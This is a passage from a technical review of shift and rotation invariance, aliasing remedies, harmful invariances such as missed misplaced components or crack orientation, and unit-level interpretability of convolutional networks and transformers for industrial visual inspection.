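Blurring before subsampling still leaves the aliasing that comes from non-linear steps. To remove all aliasing, Michaeli and colleagues treated each feature map as samples from a smooth, continuous image and allowed only operations that create no detail finer than the grid can represent. Replacing negative values with zero breaks this rule because it creates sharp corners, which contain arbitrarily fine detail. They instead used a quadratic function, a₀ + a₁x + a₂x², with coefficients learned in training. Squaring a signal at most doubles its highest frequency, so the network can apply the function on a finer grid, filter out detail too fine for the original grid, and then return to it. They also replaced the normalisation layers with ones that rescale the whole map by a single number.

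With the alias-free design, the network's answers were 100% consistent under wrap-around shifts by whole or half pixels. Adaptive polyphase sampling was equally consistent for whole pixels but reached only 93.2% for half pixels, barely above the unmodified ConvNeXt's 92.0%. The alias-free design lowered accuracy from 82.12% to 81.04%, increased training time from 84 to 418 hours, and increased the time to process an image from 1.39 to 9.16 milliseconds.

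Ordinary accuracy, however, is measured with each image in only one position. Michaeli and colleagues also measured accuracy by counting an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly at every half-pixel shift they tried. By this measure, the unmodified network fell to 73.65%, while the alias-free network stayed at 81.04%. This comparison is more relevant than ordinary accuracy if nobody controls exactly where the part lies.

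The guarantee covers only wrap-around shifts. No network can offer the same guarantee for every camera movement, because the object may leave the frame. But in the common case where a whole part lies inside the image on a uniform background, moving the part produces the same picture as a wrap-around shift. A tomographic slice that shows an entire part surrounded by evenly dark air comes close to this, but a patch from the interior of a part doesn't, because every shift brings in new material. For camera shifts of up to 10 pixels in each direction, the alias-free network had no guarantee, but its worst-case result was still 2.9 points better than the unmodified network's.

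Michaeli and Soudry (2025) extended the idea to a vision transformer in *Alias-Free ViT*. In the usual design, the mixing weights depend on the contents of the tiles, which a one-pixel shift changes. They started from a variant that mixes features instead of tiles, using weights computed from sums over the whole image. A wrap-around shift leaves those sums unchanged. Consistency under whole-pixel shifts rose from 91.4% to 99.5%, while accuracy fell from 82.0% to 81.8%. Training time grew from 69 hours to 487. The network was also steadier than the other transformers they tested when they moved the crop as a camera would.

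Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak (2026), in *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*, replaced the subsampling step with one that describes the feature map with smooth mathematical curves centred on the map's maximum. When the image shifts, the centre moves with it, so the description stays the same. They report 100% consistency and better accuracy than ordinary networks on three collections of small images. Their proof again assumes wrap-around shifts. With a real shift, a stronger response entering at the border would move the centre, just as the 5 changed the choice of grid in the row of six.

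Shifman and Weiss do offer a guarantee for real camera shifts, although it is a matter of probability. Their method assigns a score to every possible crop of the image using a fixed formula, and passes only the crop with the highest score to the network. If the image moves slightly, the same crop usually still wins, so the network receives exactly the same pixels. For an image n pixels wide, a crop k pixels wide and shifts of up to d pixels, the probability that no shift changes the chosen crop is at least

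((n − k + 1 − 2d) / (n − k + 1 + 2d))²

provided that the best crop is equally likely to be anywhere. With n = 256, k = 150 and d = 1, this is (105/109)², or about 93%. The formula needn't recognise the object. Even multiplying the pixels by fixed random numbers worked, and the method requires no new training. Applied to DINOv2, it raised adversarial robustness for the category from 93.5% to almost 99% under one-pixel shifts, and accuracy fell by less than 2 points.

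The method can miss flaws because the network receives only part of the image. In those experiments it received a 140 by 140 pixel crop of a 224 by 224 image, or 39% of the area. That is usually enough to recognise a dog or a golf ball, but the network would miss a crack in the other 61%. Smaller crops make the choice steadier but leave more of the part unchecked.

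## Which invariances help an inspection, and which hide defects?

The remedies for shift errors all assume that a part's position shouldn't affect the verdict. That is right when the fixture has slipped, but wrong when someone has mounted a sound component in the wrong place. Building in an invariance makes the model ignore a property, which is safe only if that property never determines whether the part is acceptable.

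### When ignoring a property is safe

Suppose a model is invariant to a transformation T. If the part in an image x meets the acceptance standard but the part in the transformed image Tx does not, the model still classifies both the same way, so one classification must be wrong. More training data can't fix this error, because no choice of weights makes the outputs differ.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, compare a network with an oracle, an ideal judge whose label is always right. They call a change to an image a nuisance if the oracle's label stays the same, and semantic if the label changes. In inspection, the acceptance standard serves as the oracle, so the same change can be a nuisance for one product and semantic for another. For example, a 180-degree rotation makes no difference for a washer but is a defect for a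 diode.

A network can therefore fail by changing its verdict after a nuisance change, as in the shift tests, or by keeping its verdict after a semantic one. Robustness tests usually measure only the first failure. They alter images in harmless ways and count how often the verdict changes, so a program that passed every part, including defective ones, would get a perfect score.

### A sound component in the wrong place

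MVTec AD, a standard collection for anomaly detection, covers 15 categories of objects and textures. Most of its flaws are physical damage, but *UniSLAD* (2026) notes that the cable, capsule and transistor categories also include logical anomalies. These break a rule about the presence, number, position or combination of components, even if each component looks sound. *LogicAL* (2024) lists swapped cables, faulty imprints and misplaced transistors. *Contextual Affinity Distillation for Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) classified only 37 test images as logical anomalies.

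A later collection, MVTec LOCO, concentrates on such cases. Its test set has 575 normal images, 432 with structural damage and 561 with logical anomalies, according to *Component-aware anomaly detection framework for adjustable and logical industrial visual inspection* (2023). In one of its five categories, each of a box's 15 compartments must hold one pushpin. A detector that checks only whether each small patch looks like a normal piece of pin or box could pass a box with an empty compartment.

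Defard, Setkov and colleagues (2020), in *PaDiM*, described a detector that keeps track of position. It passes flawless images through a pretrained convolutional network and, at each position in a grid, joins the responses of three layers into one list of numbers. For each position it then computes the mean μ of these lists over the training images and their covariance Σ, which records how the numbers vary together. A test patch with the list x gets the score

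M(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

and the highest score anywhere becomes the score of the whole image. This distance penalises a deviation more heavily if normal parts vary little in that direction, as *Continual Visual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026), a recent benchmark that still includes PaDiM, explains.

With a single feature, the distance is the deviation from the mean divided by the standard deviation. Suppose the feature is about 10 on a metal lead and 2 on bare board, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If a lead appears where normal parts always have bare board, its score is (10 − 2)/0.5 = 16. A detector that compares the patch with normal patches from anywhere in the image will find many other leads with a value near 10, so it will give the patch a score close to zero.

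Defard and colleagues compared PaDiM with SPADE, which searches stored normal patches for the nearest matches. On the transistor category, PaDiM had a higher pixel-level ROC-AUC (97.5% against 94.1%) but scored lower on a measure that weights small and large flaws equally (84.5% against 87.4%). SPADE was slightly ahead on cables and capsules by both measures. These averages are weak evidence about misplaced components because most flaws in all three categories are ordinary damage.

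In *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, Efe and Temizel (2026) measured a ROC-AUC of only 75.4% on MVTec LOCO's logical anomalies for PatchCore, which compares patches with a stored collection regardless of position. CSAD, which segments the components and compares their statistics with those of normal images, reached 97.7%. CSAD also captures which components are present and in what quantity, so position accounts for only some of the gap.

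### Position-specific detectors on misaligned parts

Defard and colleagues tested whether PaDiM fails when parts are misaligned, an obvious concern with this kind of detector. They rotated every MVTec AD image by up to 10 degrees and cropped it at random, in both the training and test sets. The table gives the pixel-level ROC-AUC.

| Images | PaDiM, aligned | PaDiM, misaligned | SPADE, aligned | SPADE, misaligned |
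|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 97.8% | 92.1% | 97.6% | 88.2% |
| Textures | 96.9% | 92.4% | 92.9% | 84.6% |
| All | 97.5% | 92.2% | 96.5% | 87.2% |

PaDiM lost less than SPADE, the opposite of what one would expect. One reason may be that the training images were misaligned too. If a position shows a lead in half of the training images and bare board in the other half, the mean there is 6 and the standard deviation is about 4. A lead and bare board then both score about 1, so PaDiM raises no false alarm, but it also can't detect a missing or misplaced lead there.

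PaDiM lost 5.7 points on objects and 4.5 on textures, even though a texture such as leather has no fixed layout to misalign. Much of the loss must therefore come from something other than misalignment, perhaps the resampling of pixels when an image is turned. The experiment also doesn't test a common factory problem, where the camera moves after the detector has learned from aligned parts.

Efe and Temizel came closer to that problem by testing existing detectors, unmodified, on altered images. They dimmed some test images by 20%, 40% or 60% and shrank others by 5%, 10% or 15%, which left the number and arrangement of the components unchanged. The two detectors that were best at checking the arrangement lost the most when the lighting or camera distance changed. On a random mixture of altered and unaltered images, CSAD fell from 97.7% to 68.1% and SALAD, another detector designed for logical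 anomalies, from 96.4% to 62.3%, while PatchCore fell from 75.4% to 65.7%.

An engineer can often separate camera movement from component misplacement before the model runs. Software that first aligns each image to a fixed mark on the part removes most of the shift caused by the camera, but leaves visible any component that is misplaced relative to the part.

### How pooling erases location

Nash, Kushman and Williams (2019) showed in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* that global pooling removes the information that such a check needs. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits randomly shifted, rotated and stretched on a 40-by-40-pixel canvas. They then trained a second model to generate images that fit the 256 numbers a network computes just before its output. Whatever varies among images generated from the same 256 numbers is information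 those numbers don't hold.

In the network with global maximum pooling, the generated digits kept the slant and handwriting style of the original but appeared in different places. Without global pooling, they also stayed in the right place. The estimated difference was about 4.5 nats, enough information to pick one of roughly 90 equally likely alternatives, though the estimate is rough because it comes from two bounds. Pooling raised accuracy from 98.7% to 98.9%, and losing position does no harm when the task is reading digits. In an inspection model, however, the same layer would make it impossible to detect a misplaced component.

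### Crack length and crack direction

Length and direction both affect how dangerous a crack is. For a straight crack through a large flat plate under tension, textbook fracture mechanics gives the stress intensity that pulls the crack open as

K = σ √(πa) sin²β

where σ is the tensile stress, 2a the length of the crack and β the angle between the crack and the load. The crack grows rapidly once K exceeds a limit that depends on the material. An 8 mm crack has twice the K of a 2 mm crack in the same direction. A crack across the load has the full value, and a crack along the load has a K of zero. Fibre composites behave less simply, but there too an acceptance standard may depend on both properties.

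Pooling can hide a difference in length. In the earlier line-filter example, maximum pooling gives the same value for both cracks. Average pooling gives nearly the same value for one 8 mm crack as for four scattered 2 mm cracks.

A network may also have learned to ignore size before training on images of cracks. Inspection networks often start from weights trained on ImageNet, where the same kind of object appears at different distances from the camera. Graziani, Lompech and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable CNN Pruning for Preserving Scale-Covariant Features in Medical Imaging*, looked for the layers where size information fades. A feature is scale-covariant if it changes predictably with the size of the object. For each layer, the team averaged the feature maps and fitted a linear formula to predict what share of the photograph an albatross, a kite or a racing car occupied.

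In InceptionV3, a common convolutional network, the best layer explained 85% of the variation in size among new photographs. That layer was fairly deep, but the figure was lower in the layers just before the output. ResNet-50, the network used on the engine parts, showed a similar pattern. The team then removed the last layers and used the networks to estimate the average area of cell nuclei in microscope images. The mean error fell from 81.9 to 54.9 pixels for InceptionV3 and from 70.1 to 54.8 for ResNet-50.

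The linear formula can't detect size information held in a more complicated form, so the last layers may retain more than it measured. Nuclei also differ from cracks, but microscope slides and inspection images both have a known pixel size and a controlled viewpoint, so a larger object in the image really is larger. Features trained to ignore size are therefore a poor starting point if the acceptance limit is a length.

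Rotation invariance is harmless when the model receives an image of the entire part, because turning the image also turns the part's edges, and the angle between the crack and the part stays the same. But in a small patch from the interior, with no edge in view, turning the whole part can look identical to turning only the crack. A model that is invariant to the rotation of such patches can't distinguish a crack along the load from one across it.

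### Invariance that nobody chose

Training can also produce unintended, harmful invariances. Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated this with an invertible network, which loses no information and can run backwards from its output to the image. The network computes as many numbers as the image contains, but its prediction uses only 1,000 of them, one per ImageNet category. The team combined those 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards.

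The resulting images looked like the second photograph, but the network gave them the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. The researchers could pair almost any image content with any prediction. The network's error rate was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of an ordinary ResNet-18, so the result wasn't due to an unusually poor classifier. They also found similar images for a ResNet-152, a standard network that isn't invertible, by using a search method instead of running the network backward.

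The team attributes much of the problem to cross-entropy, the usual training objective, which rewards a high probability for the right label. Once a few features are enough to predict the label, the objective gives no reward for using the others. If every rejected casting in the training set has both large pores and long cracks, a network can score perfectly using pores alone and never respond to crack length. The experiment shows that good test accuracy can't rule out this failure, but its images were artificial, so it doesn't show how often the failure would occur in a factory.

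Training a network to be more robust can make it worse at detecting small defects. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that classifiers trained to resist every small change to an image were more likely to miss small changes that altered the correct label. A crack 16 pixels long and one pixel wide changes only 0.4% of the pixels in a 64 by 64 patch. If training treats too wide a range of changes as harmless, that range can include the crack.

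### Rotated filters

An engineer can build a particular invariance into a network instead of leaving the choice to training. Group-equivariant networks, which Cohen and Welling introduced in 2016, do this for rotation by applying several rotated copies of each filter. The copies share weights, so the network learns the pattern once and detects it in each of the chosen orientations.

The line filter responds with 300 to a vertical crack and 0 to a horizontal one. A copy turned by 90 degrees does the opposite. Together, the two responses form an orientation channel, which is (300, 0) for the vertical crack and (0, 300) for the horizontal one. When the image turns by 90 degrees, the feature maps turn with it and the two entries swap, so the layer is equivariant to quarter turns. In later layers, each filter takes all entries of the channel as input, and its turned copies reorder them in the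 same way.

If the network keeps the channel to the end, an auditor can read where a line lies and which way it runs, and the acceptance rule can be an explicit last step, such as "reject any line across the load that is longer than 3 mm". If the network keeps only the larger of the two numbers, it gives 300 for both cracks. The auditor can still see that a line is present and be certain that a quarter turn won't change the response, but can no longer read the line's direction from that number.

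The layer at which a network pools over directions also matters. If it pools early, a horizontal row of short, nearly touching vertical cracks and one long horizontal crack both appear as a horizontal band of strong responses, and later layers may be unable to distinguish them. If it pools only in its last layer, the intermediate layers can still use the directions.

The guarantee covers only the rotations in the set. If the crack runs at 45 degrees, both copies of the line filter give 0 on the crack and at most 50 beside it. A trained network would probably have other filters for diagonals, but the proof covers only quarter turns. Adding more turned copies reduces the gaps but requires more computation. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent Vision*, argue that this extra computation limits how large such networks can be, and so how well they can tell similar things apart.

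### Averaging over transformations and scattering networks

Inspection features were designed to be invariant before modern neural networks existed. Rohrmus (1999), in *Invariant texture features for web defect detection and classification*, inspected continuous sheets of cloth such as silk and wool. He calculated non-linear functions of the grey values around each pixel and integrated them over all rotations and translations. An integral over every rotation has the same value whatever the cloth's initial orientation, so the invariance follows from the formula. A small neural network then classified the defects, and Rohrmus reports that the features separated them well on a collection of 3,200 textile images. But on their own, such features can't show whether a fault runs along the cloth or across it.

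Scattering networks, which Bruna and Mallat described in 2013, extend this approach to several layers. Their filters are wavelets, short wave patterns of fixed sizes and directions, so training doesn't change them. With x for the image, ψ for a wavelet, φ for a smooth averaging window and ∗ for convolution, the first two layers compute

S₁ = |x ∗ ψ₁| ∗ φ

S₂ = ||x ∗ ψ₁| ∗ ψ₂| ∗ φ

The vertical bars stand for the modulus, which is the size of a number without its sign (for complex numbers, without its phase). Without this step, averaging would cancel the line filter's response to the crack. The responses across the crack are −150, 300 and −150, which average to zero, while their sizes are 150, 300 and 150, which average to 200. Averaging still blurs the pattern inside the window, and the second layer recovers part of it by measuring how the first layer's responses vary.

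An auditor can state what each number measures, such as "the strength of vertical detail about four pixels wide in this window". The number gives the detail's position only to within the size of the window. The auditor can also tell the detail's direction if the network keeps separate numbers for wavelets in different directions, but not if it averages over them.

The main attraction is a proven limit on how much the features can change. Suppose a smooth distortion moves each point p of the image by τ(p), and the averaging window is about 2ᴶ pixels wide. Leaving out a term for how sharply the distortion bends, the change in the features is at most

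C · ‖x‖ · (2⁻ᴶ · max|τ| + max|∇τ|)

where C is a constant, ‖x‖ is the overall strength of the image and ∇τ measures local stretching and turning. For a pure shift, ∇τ is zero. A shift of one pixel with a window 32 pixels wide leaves only C · ‖x‖/32, and a wider window lowers the limit further. Stretching the image by 5% makes the second term 0.05, whatever the window. Small changes of shape therefore cause small changes in the features, and nothing forces the features to ignore size. When a crack grows from 2 mm to 8 mm, the bound becomes so loose that it says almost nothing.

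### Hierarchical invariants

The networks of Qi and colleagues handle rotation without a set of turned filters. Each filter is a radial profile multiplied by a wave that runs m times around a circle. The longer preprint of the work, *Hierarchical Invariance for Robust and Interpretable Vision Tasks at Larger Scales* (2024), gives the consequence for a filter centred on the pattern. If the pattern turns by an angle α, its response F becomes

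F · e^(imα)

where i is the square root of −1. The rotation changes only the phase, the angle of this complex number. With m = 2, a crack with a response of 40 has a response of −40 after a quarter turn and 40i after an eighth. The size is always 40. This holds for any angle, apart from errors caused by the pixel grid.

The network keeps the magnitude of each filter response and discards the phase. A crack much longer than the filter still appears as a line in the feature map, so its direction remains visible until a final layer reduces the whole map to invariant numbers. An engineer can also leave out an invariance. The single-scale version ignores translation, rotation and mirroring but retains information about size. The multi-scale version is also roughly insensitive to size, because it pools over filters whose widths double at each step. An inspection with a crack limit in millimetres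 would need the single-scale version.

The designer generates a large tree of possible features without training any filters, ranks them by how well they correlate with the labels, and passes the best to an ordinary classifier. In one test, Qi and colleagues used 10,000 images of printed digits, first unaltered and then shifted by up to two pixels and rotated by any angle. The table gives the F1 score.

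| Method | Original digits | Shifted and rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 98.60% | 33.72% |
| Small convolutional network, augmented | 48.82% | 50.78% |
| VGGNet | 100% | 69.93% |
| VGGNet, augmented | 95.68% | 95.13% |
| Scattering network | 98.95% | 56.23% |
| Hierarchical invariants | 97.45% | 94.98% |

The hierarchical invariants lost only 2.5 points under rotation. The scattering network did poorly, and Qi and colleagues present this as a failure to deliver the expected robustness. That is a little harsh, because the network's stability bound covers small distortions, not a 180-degree rotation.

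On the original digits, nearly all the hierarchical invariants' errors were confusions of 6 and 9. Roughly one in eight of the 6s and 9s, which make up a fifth of the set, was misread. This mistake follows from the proof of rotation invariance, because a 6 turned upside down is a 9 in many typefaces. An auditor could have predicted the confusion before any test, and could in the same way list the defects that a rotation-invariant inspection model would miss.

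Qi and colleagues also tested their method on detecting AI-generated pictures from eight generators. Their average F1 score was 98.68%, and 98.63% after random rotation and mirroring, while DenseNet, the best of the trained convolutional networks, fell from 95.84% to 92.23%. But a much simpler method, a cosine transform of the whole picture followed by a standard classifier, scored 98.03% and 97.87%, so the hierarchy added little on this task. The proofs ignore image borders, and the networks avoid aliasing largely by not subsampling, which takes more computation. An auditor can learn from the proofs how a feature behaves when the image is rotated, but not what the feature represents.

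### Learning the invariance from altered images

The augmented VGGNet in the table scored 95.13% on shifted and rotated digits, slightly above the hierarchical invariants. If engineers know which transformations are harmless, an ordinary network can learn to ignore them through augmentation. On accuracy alone, this is a strong argument against special designs. But the network needs enough capacity, since augmentation halved the small network's score on the original digits. Training and running VGGNet with augmentation also took 7,731 seconds on a graphics card, compared with 57 seconds for the hierarchical invariants.

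Robustness doesn't always come from augmentation, though. Efe and Temizel trained a classifier on normal images and on copies edited to break a rule, for instance by putting two pins into one compartment. One version also trained on dimmed and shrunken images, and scored 94.9% on unaltered test images and 94.1% on a mixture of unaltered, dimmed and shrunken ones. A version trained without these changes still scored 93.2% and 92.5%. It may be robust because it learned by contrasting normal and faulty parts under the same conditions, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

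An auditor can check a network trained in this way by reading its training code, which lists the transformations and their ranges. By including a transformation, the developers in effect claim that it never affects acceptance, and the auditor can look for cases where that is mistaken. For example, both versions of Efe and Temizel's classifier were trained on mirrored images and quarter turns with unchanged labels, which would be wrong for a product that must not be mounted sideways or mirrored. The auditor can also test the finished network. If 3,000 independent trials with random rotations produce no changed verdict, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate of changed verdicts is below about 0.1% for parts and rotations like those in the trials.

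The result doesn't extend to angles outside the tested range or to images unlike the sample. The auditor also can't tell from the list what else the network ignores. Graziani and colleagues measured an insensitivity to size that came from ImageNet, so a factory's own augmentation settings wouldn't show it. The list doesn't show where in the network the invariance arises either. Nash and colleagues trained a network without global pooling on digits in random places, yet the digit's location was still present just before the output.

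Harmful invariance needs a separate test, in which the auditor changes a property that determines whether a part is acceptable and checks whether the model's verdict changes too. The auditor starts with an image of an acceptable part and moves a component, lengthens a crack past the allowed limit, or rotates the crack so that it runs across the load, leaving everything else unchanged. Edited images like those of Efe and Temizel could supply the image pairs for this test, but the model might respond to a visible seam left by the editing instead of the defect. If an invariance is built into the model, the auditor can skip part of the test, because they already know from the specification which of these changes the model can't detect.

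## Are the features of convolutional networks easier for people to understand?

An auditor can use a proof to learn which changes do not affect a feature, but not what the feature responds to. Researchers have to measure that, and most have done so one unit at a time. In a convolutional network, a unit is usually one filter together with its feature map; in a transformer, it is one of the numbers the network computes for each tile. Nearly all of these measurements use everyday photographs, so they provide only indirect evidence about inspection.

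### Matching units to labelled concepts

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) combined several collections of labelled photographs and used them to test every unit against 1,197 concepts that people had already named, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours.

The method tests whether each unit detects a concept. It runs all the photographs through the network and finds the threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's responses exceed. It then enlarges each feature map to the size of the photograph and marks the region above the threshold. Finally, it compares this region with the labelled outline of each concept by computing their intersection over union across the whole collection. A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if this overlap exceeds 0.04.

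That is a lenient standard. If the marked region and the outline each cover 100 pixels, they need to share only 8 of the 192 pixels they cover together, a ratio of about 0.042. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

Human raters also checked the labels for AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained here to recognise places. People could interpret 194 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer. For those units, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, because the collection has few terms for simple patterns. The method also gives a low score to any unit whose concept is missing from the collection. A unit that responded only to incomplete fusion in a weld would count as uninterpretable, even if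 a welding inspector could easily name the defect.

ResNet detected the most different concepts in its last convolutional layer, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. All four networks are convolutional, so this ranking doesn't show whether convolution makes features easier to understand. The count also favours wide layers, since a layer with 2,048 units has more chances to match a concept than one with 256.

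One variant of AlexNet came closer to testing an architectural prior. Bau and colleagues removed the fully connected layers, tripled the last convolutional layer to 768 units and added global average pooling. The network detected many more concepts and lost only 0.5 points of accuracy. But the width and the pooling changed together, so the gain can't be credited to pooling alone.

### The same network with unreadable units

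The most informative experiment in *Network Dissection* replaced the 256 numbers at each position with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation in 256 dimensions so that no information was lost. The number of concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%, even though a next layer that first undid the rotation would give exactly the same outputs as before.

The rotation mixes the units in the same way at every position and never mixes different positions, so the network keeps its local connectivity, weight sharing, receptive fields and equivariance to shifts. But it loses most of its nameable units. Even if these architectural priors make features easier to name, they can't guarantee that a unit has a clear meaning. Something in training must favour the readable arrangement. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), again found units more interpretable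 than arbitrary axes would be.

Small changes to training can weaken that tendency. Adding batch normalisation to AlexNet raised accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but significantly reduced the number of concepts its units matched. Bau and colleagues suspect that the normalisation lets the network rotate its internal axes more freely during training.

### Asking people to predict a unit's response

A unit may be easy to understand even if no label in a collection fits it. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, therefore tested whether people could predict what a unit would do. Participants saw nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then had to choose which of two new photographs activated the unit more, a task in which guessing would be right 50% of the time.

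The study covered 767 units in nine networks, with about 30 participants for each unit. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million, and included two vision transformers. Two of the nine were trained on 400 million images, and the rest on about one million.

When shown photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and most differences between networks weren't statistically significant. No network beat GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. ConvNeXt and the vision transformers scored lower than GoogLeNet. ConvNeXt is convolutional, so the results don't clearly separate convolutional networks from transformers.

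GoogLeNet did better here than in *Network Dissection*, where ResNet outranked it. *Network Dissection* counted the different concepts in a single layer, while this study averaged over units from many layers. The rankings can differ because a network can have many different recognisable features and still contain many confusing ones.

The 80% figure also came from the easiest version of the test, in which the two new photographs were among the most extreme in the collection. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two ResNet-50 networks with less extreme photographs. People did much worse, even when the photograph that activated the unit more strongly came from the 99th percentile of the unit's responses. When the examples were synthetic images generated to activate the unit, people performed close to chance. An auditor would care most about these weaker responses, because a faint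 crack may activate a unit only moderately. Someone who has studied only the strongest examples could name the unit confidently and still be unable to predict its response to that crack.

The team also looked for properties that would predict whether a unit is easy to understand. They found no reliable relationship between how easy a unit is to understand and how concentrated its response is in one part of the image. Units that respond to fewer images weren't easier to understand either. The first result doesn't support the case for local features, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from small receptive fields, because it concerns where a unit responds within an image, not the size of its receptive field.

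### Measuring 835 networks without participants

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would cost about 25,000 dollars at that study's prices. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model trained to predict how similar two pictures look to people.

The score uses the same task. Let D⁺ be how much more the strongly activating photograph resembles the strong examples than the weak ones, on average, and let D⁻ be the same quantity for the weakly activating photograph. The estimated probability of choosing correctly is

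p = σ(α · (D⁺ − D⁻))

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability and α is a constant fitted to a small share of the human answers. If both photographs resemble the strong examples equally, p is 0.5, the same as guessing. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 such tasks.

For the units in the human study, this score had a correlation of 0.80 with people's results, close to the maximum of 0.82 that chance variation in the human answers would allow. The team also used the score to pick the easiest and hardest units it could find in GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, then tested 236 new participants on them. People did best on the units predicted to be easy and worst on those predicted to be hard.

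The team then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The average score per network ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. More accurate networks tended to have less understandable units. The correlation was about −0.5, so accuracy accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in average score between networks.

The same pattern appeared within a single network as it trained. A ResNet-50's average score rose to about 0.93 after its first pass through the training images, then declined while its accuracy kept improving. Zimmermann and colleagues hypothesise that networks first learn simple detectors for colours and shapes, which people grasp easily, and later replace them with more complex ones. The examples they show are consistent with this hypothesis.

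A correlation of −0.5 allows for exceptions. The team listed the networks that no other network beat on both measures, and the table shows five of them.

| Network | Type | ImageNet accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | convolutional | 69.2% | 0.908 |
| ResNet-50 with group normalisation | convolutional | 81.2% | 0.901 |
| EVA-02, small | transformer | 85.7% | 0.890 |
| ViT-Base with 8-pixel tiles | transformer | 85.8% | 0.871 |
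| CAFormer-B36 | convolution, then attention | 88.1% | 0.864 |

Going from GoogLeNet to that ResNet-50 raises accuracy by 12 points and lowers the score by only 0.007. The small EVA-02 transformer scores only slightly lower than the ResNet-50. An engineer who wants understandable units therefore doesn't have to give up much accuracy on photographs or avoid transformers altogether.

The study didn't compare convolutional networks and transformers as groups. Among the nine networks from the human study, ConvNeXt again ranked near the bottom with the two transformers. The comparison by layer type doesn't favour convolution either, since linear layers, which do much of the computation in a transformer, scored slightly higher than convolutional layers. Normalisation layers scored lower than both. These averages mix networks that differ in many other ways, so they can't isolate the effect of convolution.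 Wider layers also tended to have more understandable units, which agrees with the result for the widened AlexNet and suggests that an engineer could make a layer easier to audit by adding units.

### Families of rotated detectors

An architecture can make a network easier to study in ways that average scores do not show. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined the units of GoogLeNet, which it calls InceptionV1, and found that many were altered copies of one another. For example, the network has ten curve detectors, each tuned to a different orientation. Other groups of units detect the same feature at several sizes or in several colours, and later layers contain mirrored pairs, such as detectors for dog snouts facing left and right.

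The network builds a circle detector by combining curve detectors of every orientation, with weights that rotate around the centre to match the curves. The detector responds to a circle however the image is rotated. This rotational symmetry emerged in training rather than being built into the network, so it is only approximate.

Symmetry reduces an auditor's work because understanding one member of a family of features largely explains the rest. Weight sharing does the same for position, where the correspondence is exact. A fully connected network trained on images, by contrast, repeatedly learns similar line and edge detectors at different places in its first layer. Olah and colleagues consider weight sharing a key reason they could study GoogLeNet systematically, since it left them one unit to interpret instead of tens of thousands of shifted copies. The clearest benefit of a convolutional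 prior for understanding features is that it leaves fewer of them to interpret, though it doesn't make any single one easier to interpret.

The learned families are less dependable. Someone has to find them by searching through the units, a member may be missing, and one member may respond differently from the others in some cases. In inspection, a missing orientation could mean the model overlooks cracks at that angle. An auditor can test for this by rotating an image that activates one member and checking whether the others respond in turn.

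Building rotated filters into the network would remove the need to search for rotated copies of a feature. Olah and colleagues trained a network in which half of the units had 16 rotated copies each and the other half were invariant to rotation. It learned curve and boundary detectors much like those in GoogLeNet, which suggests that the families they had found were real. But they did not tune the network, and its accuracy was very poor, so the experiment doesn't show whether a competitive network would be as easy to understand.

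### Stripes left by global average pooling

Pooling can also create a visible pattern in the weights. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) plotted the weights of the last convolutional layer in several common networks and found horizontal stripes. The weights varied from top to bottom but hardly from left to right, so these filters were sensitive to whether one feature was above or below another.

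The team trained a simplified network to find the cause of the stripes. When they rotated all the training images by 90 degrees, the stripes became vertical, so the pattern reflects the photographs, in which up and down usually differ more than left and right. When they removed global average pooling, the stripes disappeared, but the final layer needed 49 times as many parameters and the network overfitted. When they pooled only from left to right, the stripes unexpectedly moved from the last layer to the one before it. The first two results held in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. In VGG19, the stripes rotated as expected but remained when the team removed pooling.

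Petrov and colleagues suggest that the network learns the stripes to preserve information about layout that pooling would otherwise discard. If so, an auditor can't assume that a network with global pooling ignores layout, because earlier filters may already have encoded part of it. The stripes could also be a problem when an inspection network starts from ImageNet weights, because its initial filters may treat vertical and horizontal arrangements differently even though a tomographic slice often has no natural top. The auditor would have to check whether further training has removed the difference.

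### Texture, shape and surface flaws

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch et al., 2019) tested whether convolutional networks rely on shape or texture when the two conflict. The test images combined the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When the answer matched either category, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, while a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet chose it about 22% of the time.

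The team then trained a ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in random artistic styles, so that texture no longer indicated the category. This network's answer matched the shape about 81% of the time. Its architecture was the same, so the convolutional priors allow a network to rely on texture but don't force it to.

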